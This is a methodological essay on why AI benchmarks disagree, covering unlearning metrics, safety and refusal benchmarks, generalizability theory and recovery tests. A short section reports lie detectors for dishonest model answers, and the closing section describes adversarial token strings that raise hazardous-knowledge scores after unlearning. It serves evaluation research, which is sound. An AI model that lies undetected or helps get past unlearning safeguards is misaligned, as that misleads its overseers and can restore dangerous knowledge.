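Suppose that two benchmarks rank four unlearning methods, from best to worst, as follows:

- Benchmark A: RMU, NPO, gradient difference, gradient ascent
- Benchmark B: NPO, RMU, gradient ascent, gradient difference

Four methods make six pairs. Both benchmarks put RMU and NPO above the two gradient methods, which accounts for four pairs. They disagree about RMU and NPO, and about the two gradient methods. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total:

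τ = (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33.

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings have a tau of −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. With only four methods, a tau of 0.33 could easily arise by chance. Nine of the 24 possible orders give a tau of at least 0.33 with benchmark A, so two unrelated benchmarks would agree at least this closely 38% of the time.

Many studies instead use Spearman's rho, the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. It has the same range as tau but not the same values (rho is 0.6 for the two rankings above), so a tau from one study and a rho from another are not comparable.

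### How noise lowers agreement

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between the models. The rest is noise, for example from the choice of questions or from randomness in the models' answers. If the noise in two tests is independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2).

If two benchmarks have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 and a true correlation of 0.9, their observed correlation is 0.9 × √0.30, or about 0.49. Even if they measured the same thing, they would correlate at only about 0.55. So low agreement alone doesn't prove that two benchmarks measure different things.

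An evaluator could estimate the reliabilities by splitting each benchmark's questions into halves and comparing the results, then use them to reverse the calculation. The correction fails if the errors are not independent. For example, if one judge makes the same mistakes on both benchmarks, those mistakes raise the agreement.

Reliability also depends on which models the evaluator compares. Suppose a score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the reliability is 100 / (100 + 25), or 0.8. If the models are more similar and their true scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, it falls to 0.5. Two benchmarks that measure the same construct with this standard error would correlate at 0.8 on the varied models and 0.5 on the similar ones.

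### Five metrics on 36 unlearned models

Researchers have made this comparison for unlearning metrics on models that take both images and text. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, applied four unlearning methods to LLaVA-1.5-7B on three benchmarks, with three random seeds each, which makes 36 unlearned models. They scored each one with five metrics:

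- Forget accuracy is the share of forget-set questions that the model still answers correctly.
- Retain accuracy is the same for the retain set.
- The membership inference score is the success of an attack that uses the model's confidence.
- Activation distance is the distance between the internal activations of the unlearned model and those of a retrained model, which had trained only on the retain set.
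- Output divergence is the difference between the two models' predicted probabilities.

These are the average taus between the metrics' rankings of the four methods:

| | Retain accuracy | Membership inference | Activation distance | Output divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 0.85 | 0.56 | −0.26 | −0.07 |
| Retain accuracy | | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Membership inference | | | −0.19 | −0.07 |
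| Activation distance | | | | 0.44 |

Khan and colleagues conclude that the metrics form two opposed groups. Forget accuracy, retain accuracy and membership inference depend on what the model outputs, while the other two measure how close it is to the retrained model. Gradient ascent, for example, ranked first by membership inference and last by activation distance. But the six taus between the groups average −0.11, so "unrelated" would describe them better than "opposed".

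They report an average tau of 0.086, compared with 0.158 for a similar test on image classification, and conclude that combining images with text makes metrics disagree more. But the ten taus in the table average 0.18, which eliminates the difference between the two settings.

The rankings are also doubtful. In the one run with published results for each benchmark, all four methods had a forget accuracy of 0% on MLLMU-Bench and 100% on UnLOK-VQA. Their retain accuracies were also equal, so neither metric can rank them. On the third benchmark, MMUBench, every model answered 25 or 26 of 30 forget-set questions correctly.

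The software probably put the tied methods in an arbitrary order. All ten taus match multiples of 1/27 to two decimal places, as would averages over nine comparisons of four methods with no ties. If the software used the same arbitrary order for forget accuracy and retain accuracy, the two metrics would have agreed perfectly on two of the three benchmarks only because of that order.

On MMUBench alone, the tau between forget accuracy and activation distance was −0.22. Without ties, this would mean that 7 of 18 pairs were in the same order and 11 in opposite orders, which unrelated metrics could easily produce. A repeat with another model, BLIP-2, compared only two methods, so tau could only be 1 or −1. It was −1 for retain accuracy and activation distance, but the two methods' retain accuracies were close, at 60% and 63%.

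### Closeness to the retrained model

The study found a correlation of −0.418 between forget accuracy and closeness to the retrained model, measured from the models' weights. Khan and colleagues take this to mean that models with lower forget accuracy are further from the retrained model, presumably because unlearning has damaged them.

The sign of the correlation depends on a convention that they do not fully explain. They convert every metric so that higher is better, which turns forget accuracy into 1 minus forget accuracy, and they describe the correlation as being with distance. Taken literally, a negative correlation would mean that better forgetting goes with a smaller distance, which is the opposite of their conclusion. Their interpretation is right only if they also reversed the distance so that it measures closeness.

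The figure is hard to use with either sign because its sample pools the models from all three benchmarks. Forget accuracy was about 0% on one benchmark, 85% on another and 100% on the third, whatever the method, and retain accuracy followed the same pattern. A correlation across all 36 models therefore mostly reflects which benchmark had the larger distances. This would also explain why the correlation for retain accuracy, 0.484, is close in size to −0.418 but opposite in sign.

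Khan and colleagues later rebuilt the study as *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, which now requires evidence that a model learned the facts before anyone tries to remove them. MLLMU-Bench failed this check. The new version covers 234 models and uses multiple-choice questions from two other datasets. In all seven combinations of model, training procedure and dataset, lower forget accuracy went with a larger activation distance (rho from −0.59 to −0.95).

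Some of this may reflect how much each method changed the model. Using the original model as a baseline avoids that problem, because it already lies at some distance from the retrained one. Of 170 models that kept a retain accuracy of at least 70%, 132 were closer than the original model to the retrained model's accuracies, but 159 were further from its activations. This suggests that a method can match the retrained model's scores without making the model more similar to it internally. The models share starting points and settings, so the 170 results are not independent, but a split this lopsided is unlikely to be noise.

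Comparisons like this do not show which metric is right. Dorna and colleagues could conclude that membership inference attacks are faithful but fragile only because they knew which of their models contained the facts.

### Safety benchmarks with the same label

Benchmarks outside unlearning disagree too, and researchers have compared more of them. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety, using at most 1,000 questions from each. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal. After dropping eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings, they calculated rho for every pair of the remaining 48.

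Benchmarks of the same capability tended to agree, but the average correlation between benchmarks of the same safety concept was 0.29 lower. Among benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. The gap was 0.21 for models released before October 2024 and 0.38 for later ones, so older, weaker models don't explain it.

Desai and colleagues also compared the benchmarks question by question. For each pair, they predicted held-out answers in two ways, first assuming that each model has a single underlying ability and then assuming that it has a separate ability for each benchmark. Assuming separate abilities raised the AUC of the predictions by 0.012 for pairs with the same capability label and by 0.032 for pairs with the same safety label. The increase for safety benchmarks is small, but it is consistent with the rankings.

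Benchmark creators intended some of the disagreement. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether a model wrongly turns down harmless requests. Their rankings correlated at −0.42 with those of refusal benchmarks, so models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Using separate abilities for the two concepts raised the AUC by 0.062, the largest increase for any pair. Both kinds of benchmark could be valid, but their results would contradict each other if both were treated as tests of "safe refusal".

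In other cases, a benchmark may not measure what it is named for. A question in the bias benchmark BBQ says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. BBQ was nevertheless the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

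Scores on bias benchmarks can also depend heavily on the method. If gender bias and racial bias are separate constructs, two tests of gender bias should agree more closely than a gender score and a race score from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the reverse. The average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average between different tests of gender bias. The same problem appeared in schoolchildren's ratings of one another in the 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed.

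### Several tendencies in one score

Two refusal benchmarks could disagree, even without noise or judge errors, because they contain different kinds of harmful request. Suppose that model X refuses 95% of direct requests and 40% of requests for copyrighted text, while model Y refuses 75% and 90%. X scores higher on a benchmark with only direct requests. On a benchmark split evenly between the two kinds, Y scores higher, with 82.5% to X's 67.5%.

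Stewart and colleagues' audit of HarmBench suggests that the benchmark measures more than one tendency. The audit found more support for separate tendencies for three types of request than for a single one. Half of the prompts are direct requests, and about a quarter ask for copyrighted text. Dividing the prompts into seven subjects instead, such as cybercrime and harassment, predicted unseen results about equally well, with a log-loss of 0.255 compared with 0.258 for the three types. The evidence against a single tendency is therefore stronger than the evidence for either division.

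Noise can't easily explain this, because extra tendencies that only fitted noise would not have improved predictions of unseen results. Harsher judging of one type of request wouldn't explain it either, since the statistical models give each prompt its own difficulty. But two language models judged the responses, and a response passed only if both gave it full marks. If these judges gave lower marks to one company's style of answering on copyright requests in particular, the results could look like a separate tendency.

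Stewart and colleagues started with four datasets from HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests, but models passed 92–94% of the prompts on three of them. When models pass nearly every prompt, noise can hide almost any agreement between datasets. With 100 prompts and a pass rate of 93%, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points. If the models' true pass rates have a standard deviation of 2 points, each dataset's reliability is only 0.38, so two such datasets would correlate at 0.38 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

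### The judge and the settings

Refusal benchmarks mostly use a language model to judge free-form answers, while many capability benchmarks check for an exact answer. Desai and colleagues used a regression to test whether two benchmarks correlate because they share a label or because they are scored the same way. When they divided scoring methods into only two groups, those that use a language model as judge and all others, the coefficient was 0.526 for sharing a scoring method and −0.058 for sharing a label.

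This is weaker evidence than it seems that the method matters more than the concept, because the sample can hardly separate the two. It contained only benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. A language model judged all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the others, so the coefficient for scoring may mostly reflect the difference between refusal and capability. The exception, a multiple-choice refusal test, did resemble other multiple-choice benchmarks more than it resembled the other refusal tests, but a single benchmark is weak evidence.

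Replacing the judge made little difference. When Llama 3.3 70B rescored four benchmarks that Qwen3-30B had judged, the correlation between refusal and over-refusal went from −0.42 to −0.48, and all the main findings held. However, two capable judges with the same instructions may share many errors.

Ordinary evaluation settings can also change a ranking. On one benchmark, Desai and colleagues told models to answer with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two-word answers, such as "west north" for a route through a house. Forty-seven of the models scored zero on all 52. The team excluded this benchmark and three others after comparing their own results with published scores for three of the models.

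Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 WMDP questions it received, and Desai and colleagues counted each refusal as a wrong answer. A low score could therefore reflect either refusals or a lack of hazardous knowledge.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) split each of five benchmarks into its prompts and its scorer, meaning the judge together with its instructions, scale and pass mark. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. The researchers scored the responses to every set of prompts with every scorer, which gave 25 combinations for each of 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt only once, so all five scorers judged the same text.

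The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's own scorer classified 97% of responses as unsafe. The other four scorers classified about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same responses as unsafe. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, whereas the strictest of the others, JailbreakBench's, requires specific harmful details.

For the typical model, the unsafe rate had a standard deviation of 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompts. The rate varied more across scorers for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Randomness in the models' answers should, if anything, inflate the variation across prompts, because changing the prompts produces new answers and changing the scorer does not. Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed the judge, its instructions and the pass mark all at once, so the design cannot show which was responsible.

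A scorer that is equally harsh on every model changes the scores but not the ranking. To look at the ranking alone, Khan and Hadfield-Menell left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer and ranked the models in each remaining combination. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models modified to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. The order in the middle was much less stable, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved by nine places. A benchmark can therefore identify extreme cases and still be a poor guide to choosing between two ordinary models.

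### Agreement by type of harm

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also asked whether agreement depends on the type of harm. They applied Campbell and Fiske's check, under which each type's average rho across different benchmarks should be higher than its average rho with other types on the same benchmark.

| Type of harm | Same type, different benchmarks | Different types, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
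| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten types passed, and the largest margin was 0.03. For fraud, a model's rank is nearly the same whichever benchmark or type of harm the evaluator chooses, so the figures reflect a general tendency to comply with harmful requests more clearly than anything specific to fraud. For privacy, a model's rank depends heavily on which benchmark the evaluator chooses.

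Noise is unlikely to fully explain why privacy tests correlate at only 0.29, even though privacy scores rest on fewer prompts than whole-benchmark scores do. If errors are independent, a score with reliability r cannot correlate with anything at more than √r, so a correlation of 0.69 with other types of harm requires a reliability of at least 0.47. Two privacy tests that reliable would correlate at 0.47 or more if they measured the same thing. However, with only 13 models, a correlation can easily be wrong by 0.2.

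Scorers may also disagree because they define harm differently. Some of the prompts with the most disagreement concern how criminals use surveillance cameras or data breaches to obtain private information. One scorer may penalise any substantial explanation, while another penalises only instructions that somebody could follow. The choice of scorer can therefore change what the benchmark measures.

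### What agreement can hide

Benchmarks that agree may share the same gaps, which is a reason to give their agreement less weight. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 170 test only for risks that the designers already understood, and that 166 rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity. The review didn't compare model rankings, so it cannot explain why two benchmarks disagree.

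The review also shows how much a safety score can depend on the weight given to each type of harm. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, but sexual requests were about 42 times as common in a collection of real conversations. Per 100,000 queries, the formula gives an estimated 7 hateful requests that the model does not refuse and about 900 sexual ones (the published table lists 120 for the latter, apparently because of a miscalculation). A benchmark that weights all types of harm equally could therefore rank two models differently from one that weights them by frequency, even if both used the same prompts and judges.

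### Lie detectors

Lie detectors score a language model's answers or internal states for dishonesty. Like results from unlearning metrics, their results on one benchmark may not transfer to others, because developers usually test them on a narrow set of lies. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) has 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models, divided among seven datasets that differ in the model's reason for lying and in what the lie is about.

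The three detection techniques the researchers tested consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially lies that nobody could identify from the conversation alone. The same detector can therefore do well on one dataset and fail on another. The researchers had labelled each answer as a lie or not, so they could count a detector's errors directly instead of inferring them from disagreement with other detectors. The result still depends on the labels, which assume that a lying model believes something other than what it says.

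### Weighing the three explanations

The studies vary different things, so they can rule out different explanations:

| Evidence | Different constructs | Noise | Judge or settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 unlearned models | Possible, but ties leave little to compare | Not ruled out | Not tested |
| 170 unlearned models compared with doing nothing | Best explanation, since scores and activations move in different directions | Unlikely | Unlikely, since it appeared across several models and learning rates |
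| 48 capability and safety benchmarks | Clear for refusal and over-refusal | Not measured | Largely inseparable from the concept, although a second judge gave similar results |
| Five harm benchmarks with exchanged scorers | Likely for privacy and similar types of harm | Unlikely for differences between scorers | Clear, but the judge and its instructions changed together |
| HarmBench audit | Likely, since several tendencies predict unseen results better | Unlikely | Possible if judges react to a company's style |
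| Lie detectors on seven datasets | Kinds of lie differ by design | Unlikely for consistent failures | Not the focus |

Researchers have examined noise less than any other explanation for weak agreement, even though it is the easiest to measure. None of these studies reports each benchmark's reliability and uses it to correct the correlations, so some of the weak correlations between safety benchmarks are probably underestimates. Noise is less likely to explain the negative correlation between refusal and over-refusal, because independent noise pulls a correlation towards zero and cannot reverse its sign.

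For unlearning, the most informative disagreement is between matching a retrained model's accuracy and matching its activations. A benchmark with more questions would make both measurements more precise, but they would still measure different things. Rankings on GEMMU also reversed when the developer changed the learning rate, but that altered the unlearned models themselves, so a valid metric should have reflected it.

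## What would show that a metric's validity transfers

Benchmarks can agree because they share a flaw and disagree because one of them is noisy, so comparing rankings cannot tell a team whether a metric from benchmark A will work on benchmark B. For that, the team needs an argument. Writing out every assumption, as Kane recommends for test scores, gives six premises:

1. On A, the metric's score depends on what the model knows.
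2. Models hold the knowledge tested on B in much the same way as the knowledge tested on A.
3. On both benchmarks, the questions cover the knowledge that somebody wants removed.
4. Both benchmarks have a reference standard, such as a retain model.
5. The threshold from A separates the same two groups of models on B.
6. Developers have not tuned their unlearning methods to the metric.

If all six premises are true, a passing score on B means what it meant on A. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 53% sure that all six are true.

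### Evidence for and against each premise

Models with a known history are the best evidence for the first premise, and the 60 models that Dorna and colleagues trained provide it for extraction strength on TOFU. The premise is false if a metric gives the same score to a model that hides the knowledge and a model that never had it, or if the metric misses deletions that really happened. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) looked for the second error in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*. They trained 502 models on two datasets, leaving out one training example at a time, and tested whether a membership inference attack could detect the omission. The attack did better than chance on average but missed many of the deletions. In one experiment, it could detect about 8% of them only by using parts of the model's hidden state that play no role in its final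 prediction.

A single example leaves little trace, so the loss of twenty authors should be much easier to detect. But Luo and colleagues also proved a limit that extends to larger forget sets. Suppose an evaluator has a separate score for each of n possible deletions and computes every score as a weighted sum of the same d measurements. If each score responds to the other deletions at most ρ times as strongly as to its own, then

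d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

An evaluator needs at least 91 measurements to tell 1,000 deletions apart with ρ = 0.1. A metric that reduces a model to a few numbers may work for the forget set used to test it and miss others.

Deeb and Roger's results count against the second premise. After the same unlearning method, low accuracy meant that the model had lost the invented birthdays, but it did not mean that the model had lost the historical dates. To support the premise, a team would have to show that a metric makes the same errors on fine-tuned and pretrained facts when the subject, wording and number of exposures are matched.

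For the third premise, a team can draw questions at random from a complete list of facts, or show that reworded and indirect questions give the same result as direct ones. Often the results differ. When Peleg and colleagues replaced an earlier set of test questions with their own broader one, every method they tried seemed to cause less forgetting and more damage. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) reports an extreme case in a small model trained on artificial facts. One attribute of each subject determined another, as if everyone born in Leeds were a nurse and everyone born in York a teacher. Fine-tuning all the weights to erase the first attribute left the second almost intact, so anyone could still work out the first from it. A test with questions about only the first attribute would have shown nearly complete forgetting.

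A retain model only partly satisfies the fourth premise. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives three reasons not to treat the model as a gold standard: the retain set may contain clues to the forget set, the model depends on one training recipe, and other equally valid models may exist. A team can measure how much retain models vary by training several with different recipes. If their scores range from 0.30 to 0.45, an unlearned model that differs from one of them by 0.05 has not failed.

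WMDP shows how easily the fifth premise can fail. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option answers 46% of the biosecurity questions correctly, so the floor may be far above the usual 25%. A preference for long answers could fully explain the 45.2% that Kim and colleagues measured after RMU. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made a stricter version by removing the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the original 1,273. A 25% threshold may be reasonable on that version, but a team would need to test models with and without the knowledge to confirm it.

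The sixth premise concerns what developers have done with the metric. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, warn that fixed metrics invite gaming, in line with Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The gaming need not be deliberate. If a developer tries 27 settings of a method, as Dorna and colleagues did, and keeps the one with the best score, chance alone will make that setting look about two standard errors better than it is, even when all 27 are equally good. Testing the chosen model on fresh questions corrects this, but does not help if the method exploits the metric itself, for example by teaching the model to refuse. Similar gains on a different kind of metric that the developer never used would support the premise.

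### A crossed design

Comparing TOFU with RWKU cannot show which of their many differences affected a metric. A crossed design can, because it combines every level of one factor with every level of the others. A team might use:

- two origins of knowledge, fine-tuning and pretraining
- three subjects, such as private people, a novel and a technical field
- two model sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters
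- four unlearning methods, such as gradient difference, NPO, RMU and refusal training

The first three factors make 12 combinations. Each combination could have ten models with the knowledge, ten without it, and twenty from which it has been unlearned (five settings of each method), for a total of 480 models.

Nobody knows in advance whether the facts have been removed from each of the 240 unlearned models or only suppressed. The team can estimate this with Deeb and Roger's retraining test, and use their frozen-layer technique to build some models in which the facts are certain to be only suppressed.

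The design also needs models with partial knowledge. Luo and colleagues give the example of a request to delete items 1 and 2. A score that responds only to item 1 differs between a model that has lost items 1 and 2 and one that has lost items 3 and 4, so it seems to work. The flaw appears only when the evaluator includes a model that has lost items 1 and 3, which gets the same score as the correct deletion. In the crossed design, the team could add models that learned half of each person's facts.

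To test thresholds, the team would treat each combination of origin and subject as a benchmark, set the threshold on all but one of them, and count the errors on the one left out. It would repeat this until each benchmark had been left out once. Luo and colleagues also set thresholds on some models and tested them on others, but both groups came from the same task. That guards against thresholds that work by chance but doesn't show whether they would work on a new benchmark. If a threshold misclassifies 7% of models on the benchmarks used to set it, it has transferred reasonably well if it misclassifies 9% on the remaining one, but not if it misclassifies 40%.

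### Generalizability theory

In 1972, Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out a way to analyse such a study, called generalizability theory. It divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources, then predicts how reliable the scores would be under a different design. The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to distinguish, and facets are the conditions that could have been different.

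*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the theory with simulated data in which three language models grade 120 pieces of writing. Each model grades every piece five times with each of four wordings of the instructions. The pieces of writing are the object of measurement, and the models, wordings and runs are facets. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agree closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94. But if another model or wording would have been equally acceptable, the reliability of a single grade is only 0.74, mostly because the models disagree about which pieces are better.

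For the transfer of validity, the object of measurement is the metric, the facet is the benchmark, and the score is the metric's faithfulness, measured as an AUC. Each AUC is then the sum of

overall average + metric effect + benchmark effect + metric-by-benchmark interaction + error.

The benchmark effect is harmless for choosing a metric, because it makes all metrics look better or worse together. The interaction is the failure to transfer: a metric does better on some benchmarks and worse on others than its average would suggest. With n benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient is

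G = σ²(metric) / [σ²(metric) + σ²(interaction)/n + σ²(error)/n].

It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means the ranking of the metrics would probably hold on other benchmarks of the same general kind.

Suppose σ²(metric) is 0.004 and σ²(interaction) is 0.006. With 30 models of each kind per benchmark, σ²(error) is about 0.003, and a study with one benchmark has a G of 0.31. Using ten times as many models would raise G only to 0.39, and it could never exceed 0.40, because adding models doesn't reduce the interaction variance. Using four benchmarks with 30 models of each kind on each would raise G to 0.64, and would take 240 models in total rather than the 600 in the larger single-benchmark study. If these variances were realistic, further meta-evaluations on TOFU would do little to show which metrics work elsewhere.

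In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured the same kind of ceiling in benchmarks where a language model grades the answers. With a single grader on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the coefficient cannot exceed 0.60 however many questions the evaluator adds. The ceiling rose to 0.80 with only current-generation graders, and to 0.99 when graders compared two answers instead of scoring each separately. The size of an interaction therefore depends heavily on the measurement method, so a team has to estimate it for unlearning metrics rather than borrow it from another field.

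Testing only a few benchmarks gives a poor estimate. In Kishore's example, which has only three grading models, the 95% interval for how much the models differ in severity runs from 0.02 to 4.1. A team that will only use the benchmarks it has tested can avoid part of the problem by treating them as fixed, so that the interaction no longer counts as error. However, the team then can't draw conclusions about a new benchmark.

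A metric can be reliable without being valid. Kishore built in a flaw that made all the grading models reward longer answers, and none of the checks on reliability or on agreement with human graders revealed it. Similarly, an analysis of raw unlearning scores could find that a metric is highly consistent even though it rewards refusal. Analysing AUCs from models already known to have or lack the target knowledge is safer, provided that some of those models have the knowledge but suppress it.

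### Two metrics with the same average

Suppose a team tests two metrics on four benchmarks, the last of which is the only one with pretrained knowledge, and gets these AUCs:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric X | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Metric Y | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

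X and Y have the same average, but only Y transfers. Predicting each metric's score on the fourth benchmark from the first three gives about 0.92 for X, which is off by 0.37, and 0.84 for Y, which is off by less than 0.03.

Chance cannot explain X's result. With 30 models of each kind, an AUC of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the true value is very unlikely to be near 0.9. Y's scores, however, vary less than they usually would by chance alone.

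In the terms of generalizability theory, 57% of the variation in the table comes from differences between the benchmarks and 43% from the interaction between metric and benchmark (which here includes error). None comes from differences between the metrics' average AUCs, so a leaderboard that ranked metrics by that average would show a tie.

The team can also predict the AUC on a fifth benchmark if it assumes that the benchmarks are a random sample from a normal distribution. The 95% prediction interval is 0.77 to 0.90 for Y and covers nearly every possible value for X. Real benchmarks are not a random sample, so even Y's interval is too narrow.

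X may still be the better choice for some purposes. A company that deletes fine-tuned records similar to those in the first three benchmarks would make fewer mistakes with X than with Y. But those results don't justify using X for pretrained knowledge.

### Substitutes for the missing retain model

This design is fairly easy to apply to fine-tuned facts, but the pretrained half needs models that never learned the subject. Liu and colleagues, who built ContinuousBench, say that pretraining with and without a dataset is the ideal way to measure what the dataset teaches, but is prohibitively expensive. Three approaches come close to providing a true retain model.

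One method is to filter the subject out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.4% of documents in the main training phase. They recommend the models as a test-bed for unlearning, and the comparison concerns real knowledge of the kind WMDP tests.

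Their results already show that multiple-choice accuracy can't reliably distinguish suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge. They compared the filtered models, which had never been trained on the text the filter removed, with ordinary models treated by circuit breaking, a method that redirects a model's internal activations on hazardous text. The treated models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on the stricter set of biosecurity questions. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly restored the treated models' knowledge and had no such effect on the filtered models, so the treated models had still held the knowledge despite their lower scores.

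The filtered models are imperfect retain models. Filtering also removed a lot of harmless biology from their training data, so a metric might separate them from the unfiltered models by detecting that gap. Some relevant text may also have passed the filter. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, little more than the longest-option rule achieves, so even the unfiltered model may have little of the relevant knowledge.

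Later work addresses the loss of harmless text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual words or passages instead of whole documents. *DETER* (2026) adds active suppression, which trains the model against the unwanted text during pretraining. The resulting model may be safer, but it is a worse reference because it has seen the text. The experiments also used models of up to about 1 billion parameters, with medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

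Fully synthetic pretraining offers much tighter control. Iofinova and Alistarh generate facts as triples of a subject, a relationship and an object, then write them as sentences in an artificial language where every token has a single role. In the basic version, a model with 31 million parameters learns six attributes for each of 120,000 subjects, with 400 possible values per attribute. Training to about 95% accuracy takes a day on one GPU. The developer knows every fact and every link between facts, and can pretrain as many retain models as needed.

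Iofinova and Alistarh describe this as trading realism for precise measurement. The model is trained on each fact 460 times in nearly the same form, and it has no natural language, general knowledge or assistant training. It also appears to store facts inefficiently, at about 0.65 bits per parameter compared with an earlier estimate of 3.6 for language models. A metric that depends on where or how a model stores facts could easily behave differently in a larger model.

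A third approach is to insert facts into an otherwise ordinary pretraining corpus. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained eight main models, covering two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters) and two amounts of text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens), each with and without the insertions. The insertions include artificial biographies, passages from books and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and removed matching documents from the rest of the corpus. The models without insertions can serve as retain models for all of these texts.

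With this design, evaluators can see how a metric depends on exposure. Wei and colleagues used the LOSS attack, one of the metrics from Dorna and colleagues' study, to distinguish inserted biographies from similar ones that the largest model had never seen. The AUC was 0.54 for biographies inserted once, 0.65 for four times, 0.90 for 16 times and 1.00 for 64 times. The same metric on the same model is therefore nearly useless for rare facts and perfect for frequent ones. (These AUCs compare texts within one model, so they are not on the same footing as the faithfulness scores, which compare models.)

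A team can now do the reweighting that TOFU does not allow. If half of the facts in a new benchmark appeared once, 30% four times and 20% 16 times, the expected AUC would be 0.5 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.90, or about 0.64. This assumes that only exposure matters, and exact copies of a biography only crudely imitate how King appears in novels, reviews and interviews. The number of insertions is also a poor guide to memory by itself. Texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training left no measurable memory by the end, and memory was weaker with the larger corpus even when texts were inserted equally often.

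| Substitute | What it controls | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining | Exposure to a real subject | Exact control over what the model lacks; harmless text about related subjects |
| Synthetic pretraining | Every fact, link and exposure | Natural language, general knowledge and realistic size |
| Inserted facts | Which facts appear, how often and when | The dense links between a real subject and the rest of the corpus |

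These weaknesses differ, so a metric that worked with all three would have fairly strong support. If it worked only on synthetic models, it would probably depend on their simplicity.

### Recovery tests that teach the answers

Retraining a model or attacking it with prompts after unlearning can bring knowledge back, but it can also supply knowledge that was not there. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes two principles for such tests. Minimal information injection means that a test should add as little information to the model as possible. Downstream task awareness means that it should account for the different ways people will use the model.

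To illustrate the first principle, they turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5 on some of them. Phi-1.5 is older than TOFU, so its original training data could not have included the invented authors. Its accuracy also rose on questions outside the new training set, presumably because the questions share patterns. A team that retrained an unlearned model on some authors could therefore mistake a rise in accuracy on others for recovered knowledge.

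The second example from Feng and colleagues is an attack that adds a string of 100 tokens to every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, the string can carry about 1,500 bits. They estimate that encoding the answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 four-option questions would take 1,430 bits. The string therefore has room for the answers, but this doesn't show that it contains them, and the attackers had tuned it on fewer than ten questions. In a more persuasive experiment, Feng and colleagues tuned a string on a copy of Llama 3.2 1B that had memorised the WMDP biosecurity test, then gave it to the original model, which had not undergone unlearning. Accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have improved the model's test technique rather than its knowledge of biology, but either way a rise in accuracy after an attack does not prove that unlearning had failed.

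Feng and colleagues recommend a fixed limit on how much information an attack may add. If a retain model exists, a better control is to retrain it in the same way as the model being tested, as Dorna and colleagues did, because both models then gain the same information from the test.

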